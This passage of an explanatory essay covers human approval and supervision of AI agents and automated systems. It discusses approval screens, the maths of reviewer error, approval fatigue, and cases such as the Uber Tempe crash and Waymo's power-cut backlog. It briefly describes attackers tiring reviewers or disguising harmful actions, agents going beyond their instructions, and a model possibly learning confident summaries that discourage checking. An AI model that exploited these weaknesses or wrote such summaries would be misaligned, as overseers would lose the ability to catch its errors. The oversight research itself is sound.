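The answers differ between actions, so designers should choose between approval and supervision, like the level of automation, for each kind of action rather than for the whole agent. IMDA describes this approach in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy may read files without asking, but needs approval to edit them, run system commands or fetch something from the internet. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a command can last for a whole project. The user therefore has to approve the first edit in a session, but can at most stop later ones. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

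Many developers want a similar mixture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, while 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They have moved from approval to supervision and are still paying attention, but the number of interruptions does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

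Choosing action by action can fail because permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. The refund agent could stay within its £50 limit and still send the same fraudster forty refunds of £45. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequences. The shop could also require approval for any refund that would take a customer's monthly total above a set limit.

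A mixed design often gives one person both roles. The driver, for example, is on the loop for speed and in the loop for steering. In the shop, one employee may approve deletions and supervise refunds.

Holding both roles can make supervision worse. Someone who helps run a process may find it harder to judge from the outside, and each deletion that needs approval takes attention away from the refunds. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions. If one person must do both jobs, they suggest that the system show that person where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

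## Designing an approval step that catches errors

In the shop's mixed arrangement, an employee approves every account deletion that the AI agent proposes. Suppose the screen shows only "Delete account 4417 at the customer's request". The employee cannot tell whether the customer asked for a deletion or only asked to stop receiving marketing emails, so the approval step delays every deletion and catches few mistakes.

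### What an approver needs

An approver needs independent evidence, enough time, the competence to judge the case, the authority to refuse, and an assurance that refusing will not count against them.

Evidence is independent if it does not come from the agent whose work the approver is checking. The customer's email is independent, but the agent's summary of it is not, because an agent that misreads the email will repeat the mistake in its summary. Anthropic applied this principle to the automated check that can replace the user's approval in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. The check performed worse when the engineers also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier commands.

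The screen also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, and an uninformative approval prompt played a part in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

Reading evidence takes time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 33 seconds with a screen that set out the relevant history. At 33 seconds per case, one person could decide at most about 108 cases an hour.

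A competent approver knows the work being approved. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Developers who find an agent's code hard to follow sometimes accept it because it passes its tests, according to research that Wu and colleagues cite. Passing the tests is weak evidence that the code is correct if the agent also wrote them.

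Approvers are unlikely to use their authority to refuse if they are penalized for it. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, said in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that if there is a penalty, "no one's going to push the red button". An employee whose manager counts completed requests is penalized slightly by every refusal, even without a reprimand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and choosing approvers who do not benefit from the approval.

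The ordinary user of an AI agent does not meet that last condition. The user both wants the task finished and has to check the agent's work, so every careful check delays the user's own task. Mitchell and colleagues point out this double role. An office can avoid it by having someone else approve the agent's work, which isn't possible for a person working alone.

### When review reduces errors

Review can add errors as well as remove them, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct outputs. Suppose an AI decides whether to pay or reject each invoice, and a clerk can reverse the decision. Three numbers determine whether the clerk helps:

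- p is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- c is the share of those errors that the clerk catches and puts right.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the clerk wrongly overturns.

The clerk removes errors at a rate of p·c and adds them at a rate of (1−p)·f. Review therefore reduces errors only if

p·c > (1−p)·f, or equivalently p > f / (c + f).

A reviewer who sometimes overturns correct decisions can add more errors than they remove if the AI is already accurate. Suppose a clerk catches 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 5% of 1,000 invoices wrong, the clerk corrects 30 of the 50 errors and introduces about 10 new ones, which leaves about 30. If the AI gets only 0.5% wrong, the clerk corrects 3 of the 5 errors but still introduces about 10, which leaves about 12. This clerk reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above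 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error that gets through costs H and a wrongly overturned output costs W, review is worthwhile when

p·c·H > (1−p)·f·W.

At an error rate of 0.5%, the clerk is worth having if H is more than about 3.3 times W. Suppose a wrong decision costs the office £400, while reversing a correct one costs £10 because the supplier complains and the office soon fixes it. Per 1,000 invoices, the clerk saves £1,200 by catching errors and loses about £100 through wrong reversals, a gain of roughly £1.10 per invoice. If the clerk's time costs £20 an hour, the review pays for itself only if it takes less than about 3.3 minutes per invoice.

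An organisation can estimate c by planting known errors among real cases, and f by having someone recheck a sample of the outputs that reviewers overturned. Most published figures cover neither, but two 2026 experiments measured both.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. One group saw only a short description of each action. A second group saw the action's exact details, and a third saw those details with the user's instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. A fourth group saw the same facts as the log, arranged around the action's overall consequence. In Yan's experiment, described earlier, one group approved or denied all 18 of an assistant's actions. The table compares these results with those for Anthropic's automated check, which makes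 a quick first pass, then looks more carefully at whatever the first pass would block.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (c) | Correct actions refused (f) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a short description | 45% | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Person with a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Person with a summary of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Person approving all 18 actions (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
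| Automated check, first pass only (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Automated check, both passes (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The people's break-even rates are much higher than the clerk's 1.6%, mainly because they refused far more than 1% of the good actions. Better evidence helped them catch more violations, but they also refused more good actions, so the break-even rate hardly changed. If 10 of 1,000 actions were bad, people shown the summary of consequences would stop about 3 more bad actions than people shown the short description, but also about 58 more good ones. That could still be worthwhile, since a user can usually retry a refused action but may be unable to undo a data leak.

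The figures are rough. Each screen had only 20 volunteers, and people who rarely see a bad action may refuse fewer actions, both good and bad. Anthropic's 83% comes from 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Still, an approval step with a low f can be useful even when errors are rare, though designers tend to ask only about c.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

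When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Missing an event because the aid didn't mention it is an error of omission, and following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission. Both are examples of automation bias. The students had independent evidence and were free to ignore the aid, so an approval step needs more than those two conditions to catch errors reliably.

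In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability can therefore help if it covers both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that each of 25 criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial, and paid them according to their accuracy. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

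A second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), extended the experiments to loans. People were more accurate with the algorithm's advice than without it, but they could not tell how good its predictions were and did not rely on it more when it was right. In terms of the formula, they overturned outputs without knowing which were wrong. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on this work, adds that the risk scores made participants more averse to risk. None of the participants were judges or loan officers, who might use such advice differently.

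In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI improved the results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made them worse when the AI was better.

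The formula predicts that last result, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. But the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and in most of them the person and the AI had much the same information. The average is therefore weak evidence about an employee who can telephone the customer, and so has something to add even if the AI is better at reading emails.

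The 2026 studies add evidence about a different task from weighing one prediction against another. In this task, an agent's user accepts or refuses a long series of actions, most of them harmless, while trying to get something else done.

### Approval fatigue

Users who have answered many approval prompts tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this fatigue a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on attackers who might deliberately tire reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

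Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It inferred that many users were clicking by reflex. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. If 3% of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 97%. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would also accept 97%, but would catch only 3% of the bad ones on average. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The comparison with plans is also uneven, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of another approach.

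OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex accepts an even larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. It approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in a sample described by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Yet it refused about 90% of artificial test cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

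Anthropic's test with planted commands, described earlier, is much better evidence of carelessness, because every tester saw a request they should have refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

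Some software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same pattern in themselves. They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. This is a problem for tools that learn from past approvals which actions to allow, because some of those approvals may reflect tiredness rather than consent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop in training, though they present it as a risk and not as something they have observed. If developers reward a model for winning approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

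### Review at a company that doubled its output

Approving an agent's actions is a separate job from reviewing its code. Wu and colleagues point out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code, as when an agent reads a private file while working. The best long-term evidence on code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted) per engineer within a year.

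The developers roughly reached the goal after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 (relative to before) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
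| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work. The company's target counted only merged changes, which also gave reviewers a reason not to delay any.

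It is less clear that the code got worse, because the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain don't lead to a reversal. The automated reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the AI may have written code with fewer mistakes. Approving a good change without comment is also sensible.

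Reviewers also examined AI-written code rather than simply approving it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

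Such comparisons can easily mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source projects reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users of AI accounted for it.

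### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An approval step can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they don't simply adopt it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think about an AI's suggestion: asking them to decide before they saw it, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. People who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion with an explanation from the start. They still followed some wrong suggestions, and they liked the more demanding designs less.

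*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested giving people advice selectively after they had made their own judgment. Participants estimated the risk posed by 50 defendants, and after each estimate a program either showed or withheld an algorithm's score. Showing the score only when it was likely to help led to better decisions than always showing it. Participants judged first in both conditions, so the improvement came from choosing when to show the score.

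The evidence for judging first is reasonably good for short decisions with a definite answer, such as reading a scan or assessing a claim. But the person does the whole job, so the machine saves little or no time. If an agent has changed 40 files, judging first would mean writing the code again. A more practical version is to ask the user beforehand which files the agent should need to change, then compare the answer with what it did. None of the studies described here tested this.

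### Fewer prompts and deliberate friction

Sending more cases to a person can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a dangerous action that arrives after 300 harmless ones, when the reviewer is used to clicking "approve". Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong, and a filter can pick out 100 actions that include 8 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees only these 100 and catches 60% of the errors stops about 5. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 would need to catch at least 48% of the errors to do as well, and would wrongly refuse about ten times as many good actions at the same rate of false refusals. The filter also raises the error rate among the reviewed cases from 1% to 8%, well above the clerk's break-even point.

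The evidence that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts is weaker than this reasoning suggests. In Yan's third group, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and asked the participant about the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants in this group blocked 54% of those 7, slightly less than people who had to approve every action, but they saved time and refused fewer necessary actions. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so the decline over 50 prompts in Anthropic's test is more relevant to a working day.

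The safest way to remove approval prompts is to limit what the agent can damage. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit files and run commands without affecting anything outside. In the sample described by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. If too many routine actions still require review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises changing the sandbox's boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

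Deliberate friction instead makes each approval slower. Users might have to wait briefly, give a reason, or answer a question suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, "what evidence would change your mind?" The waiting condition in Buçinca's experiment offers some support, but real users, unlike participants in an experiment, can switch the friction off. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files.

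Friction therefore belongs on rare and serious actions. Having to type a customer's name before deleting the account is tolerable 20 times a day, and it makes the employee look at the name. If staff had to do the same for 980 refunds, they would probably copy and paste the names.

### Explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable difference between experiments in which the AI explained its answers and those in which it did not. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people an AI's proposed solutions to mazes and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the route much easier than solving the maze.

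An explanation is useful if the approver can check it quickly. For example, the approver can check "The customer asked for deletion" in two seconds if the relevant sentence in the customer's email is highlighted.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* allows a comparison between giving people more facts and arranging those facts better. Most of the fall in approvals of bad actions came from adding the facts. Arranging them around the consequence cut these approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate ranged from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where each group approved 7 of 30. A designer with a limited budget should first make sure the facts are on the screen.

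A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

### Second reviewers

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on whether either reviewer can overturn a decision alone or both must agree. Suppose two clerks each catch 60% of errors and overturn 1% of correct decisions, and their mistakes are independent. If either can overturn a decision, they catch 84% of errors and overturn about 2% of correct decisions. If both must agree, they catch 36% of errors and overturn 0.01% of correct decisions.

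When errors are rare, the second rule is better. With 5 errors in 1,000 invoices, one clerk working alone left about 12. If a second clerk has to confirm each reversal, about 3 errors remain, and the second clerk checks only about 13 invoices. Anthropic's automated check works the same way, so after its second pass it wrongly blocks far fewer actions but also catches fewer bad ones. When a missed error would be disastrous, as with deleting a live database, letting either reviewer refuse makes more sense.

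Reviewers are seldom independent. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, with a fourth colleague, repeated their flight experiment with two-person crews. The pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid did not mention and to follow its wrong advice. Both members of a pair had the same screen and aid, and each may have relied on the other to check.

The automated check missed 116 of Anthropic's 1,053 planted commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those. They stopped 6, probably because commands that looked harmless to the software also looked harmless to people. Adding a human approver would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

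A second reviewer is more likely to catch what the first missed if the two use different evidence. In the shop, software could compare the account number with the sender's address, while the employee reads the email to see what the customer wanted. The software would catch a deletion of the wrong account, and the employee would catch a deletion the customer never requested.

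## Designing a supervisor's role that allows intervention in time

A supervisor, unlike an approver, has a deadline. To prevent harm, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm happens:

notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm

The time needed to intervene is counted from when a sign of trouble first reaches the supervisor, which may be long after the fault began. It includes the time the intervention takes to work, such as the seconds a car needs to stop after the driver brakes.

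Suppose the shop's AI agent is removing duplicate customer records and starts deleting the wrong ones, ten every second. A supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice, 10 to understand, 3 to decide and 2 to press stop. In those 20 seconds the agent deletes 200 records. If the shop can rebuild only five by hand, the time budget is half a second, which nobody could meet. If the shop limits the agent to one deletion every 5 seconds, the budget rises to about 25 seconds, which the same supervisor can meet.

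### How well people watch

Noticing that something is wrong is the hardest step to rely on. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance held up.

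Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied 40 people who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had a machine to help them. In a simple flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software looked for faults in the aircraft's systems. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

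*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail an earlier version of the method, with 24 people. Sixteen faults appeared on four gauges every ten minutes, and the software dealt with either 14 or 9 of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the wandering pointer and press a key.

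In the 1993 experiment, people with variable automation caught about 80% of the faults that the software missed, while people with constant automation caught only about a third. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In the earlier version, people with constant automation did equally badly whether the software caught 14 faults or 9. They seem to have stopped checking because the software behaved consistently, even when it performed poorly. When the software failed completely for the last 20 minutes, the people with constant automation improved but never caught up with the other group.

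"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. The researchers had told participants in the earlier version to concentrate on steering and fuel, so participants were partly following instructions when they neglected the gauges. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody should call a person complacent without first working out how often an ideal observer would have looked. The design problem is much the same, because a supervisor with other work to do will miss failures whether or not the neglect is reasonable.

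Supervisors monitor better for a while if they have no other work. When monitoring was their only task, participants in the 1993 study caught nearly every failure, however reliable the software was. But the sessions lasted half an hour and failures occurred every few minutes, whereas a real supervisor may wait weeks for one. Mackworth's participants also had no other task, and they got worse over time.

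### How quickly drivers take over

An alert can spare the supervisor from having to notice a problem unaided. Most experiments on drivers measure the time between a car's alert to take over and the driver's first response. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

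Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over control from the automation when there was no emergency. The median response time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, and the slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. Allowing only the median time would be too short for half of the drivers, so a designer needs to plan for the slow end of the range.

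Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take back the controls. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A takeover time of 3 seconds may be enough for a driver who only has to brake, but not for one who has to steer through a complicated junction.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

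| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, about 107 metres away, and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
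| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, although the company had trained its operators to watch for them.

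The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop with full braking. A driver who spotted the pedestrian when the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds to start braking. But the car was then still in a curve, where drivers rarely look so far to the side. From the end of the curve, an attentive driver would have had only 1.9 seconds to start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That is plausible, but the operator would have had little time to spare, since drivers in experiments take 2.7 seconds on average to respond even after an alert.

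An early alert would have given the operator enough time to brake. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned her that it was about to hand back control, and she took control 3 seconds later. If the car had alerted her when it first detected the pedestrian, the same response time would have left her 2.6 seconds to brake, and braking needed 2.1. An alert when the software identified an emergency would have come too late.

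The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for someone who needed 3 seconds to respond, and would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car did not have time to stop, but in 17 of the 20 variations it slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo ran the simulation on its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

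The operator's job was to watch the road and the software, hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, report unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. That night she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the software, and it listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

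Uber had plenty of warning that its supervisors might not watch. In less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, even though managers seldom checked footage from the cameras facing the operators. Five months before the crash, it removed the second person from each car. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her case only partly fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, because she broke a clear rule, but Uber had made her attention its main protection against a failure it expected.

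### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were paying attention. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army first advised against using automatic mode. It changed its view after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot faced ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each step of the response.

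On the first occasion, in March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft appeared to be flying straight at the Patriot crew, and it did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

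The crew had a minute, much longer than was available in Tempe, but they could do little with it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it continued to descend. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

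Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the missile searched for the nonexistent target and found a US Navy F-18 instead. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports three deaths in the two incidents.

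The officer had, in effect, approved a shot without knowing it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what they had learned in training and from their commanders. MIT Technology Review reports that a Defense Science Board inquiry also criticised an operating procedure that was "largely automatic".

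According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the two incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign. After the second, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule removed much of the protection Patriot was there to provide. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

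A general who asked for Hawley's help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley recommends longer training on difficult and ambiguous cases instead of rote drills. The Army has added cases like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley remains pessimistic because similar mistakes still occurred in later tests when events did not follow the script.

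### How many machines one person can supervise

All of these people supervised a single system. When one person looks after several machines, each of them may have to wait its turn. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure of how many robots a person can handle, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person spends on it when it needs attention. The number of machines one person can in theory look after is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one for the machine the person is helping at that moment. If each vehicle runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, that number is 60.

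This assumes that the vehicles ask for help one after another, with no gaps and no overlaps. Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle waits two minutes on average before it gets its minute of help, fan-out drops from 60 to about 21. A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one, needs time to work out what is going on, or has not noticed that the vehicle needs help. In simulations that Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2008, including these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles one person could supervise by up to 67%. Failing to notice or understand the situation caused most of the delay.

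Suppose three people look after 100 vehicles, and each vehicle needs one minute of help an hour. That makes 100 minutes of work an hour for people who have 180 minutes between them. If calls for help come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 30% of calls will have to wait, and that the average wait, including calls answered immediately, will be about 13 seconds.

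Suppose something makes all 100 vehicles call at once. The three people help three vehicles a minute, so the last one waits about 33 minutes and the average wait is about 16. To keep every wait within two minutes, the company would need 34 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, though they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to the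 congestion.

The remote workers do not watch a car continuously, so they are not supervisors in the sense used so far. The car makes a referral, passing a single case to a person, and at a dark junction it may wait for the answer. People normally have plenty of time to answer because the car has stopped, but during the power cut the stopped cars caused problems. At a city hearing described by the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, officials reported that at least three Waymo cars had obstructed emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes. The same surge slowed Waymo's answers on its telephone line for emergency crews.

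The fan-out formula treats the cars as independent, but one event produced all of the requests, and some stranded cars blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote workers deal with each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, so some cars might not have been able to reach a person.

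Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the number of requests depends on when the software is set to request help. Waymo responded by changing the software to give the cars information about power cuts and let them cross dark junctions more decisively. That is probably better than hiring enough staff for the worst day, provided the cars can judge those junctions correctly.

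Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of the 70 have other responsibilities, and not every car is on the road at once, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the workload. If a tenth of the fleet called in the same minute and each call took a minute, the last car would wait about four minutes, or about 42 minutes if the whole fleet called.

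Companies differ in what they let remote workers do. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff do not drive the cars. Some of them can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h, but had done so only in training. Tesla told the US senator Ed Markey that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 16 km/h as a last resort, according to TechYes (2026). Remote driving can clear a blocked road sooner, but the worker must react as quickly as a driver in the car while working over a video link.

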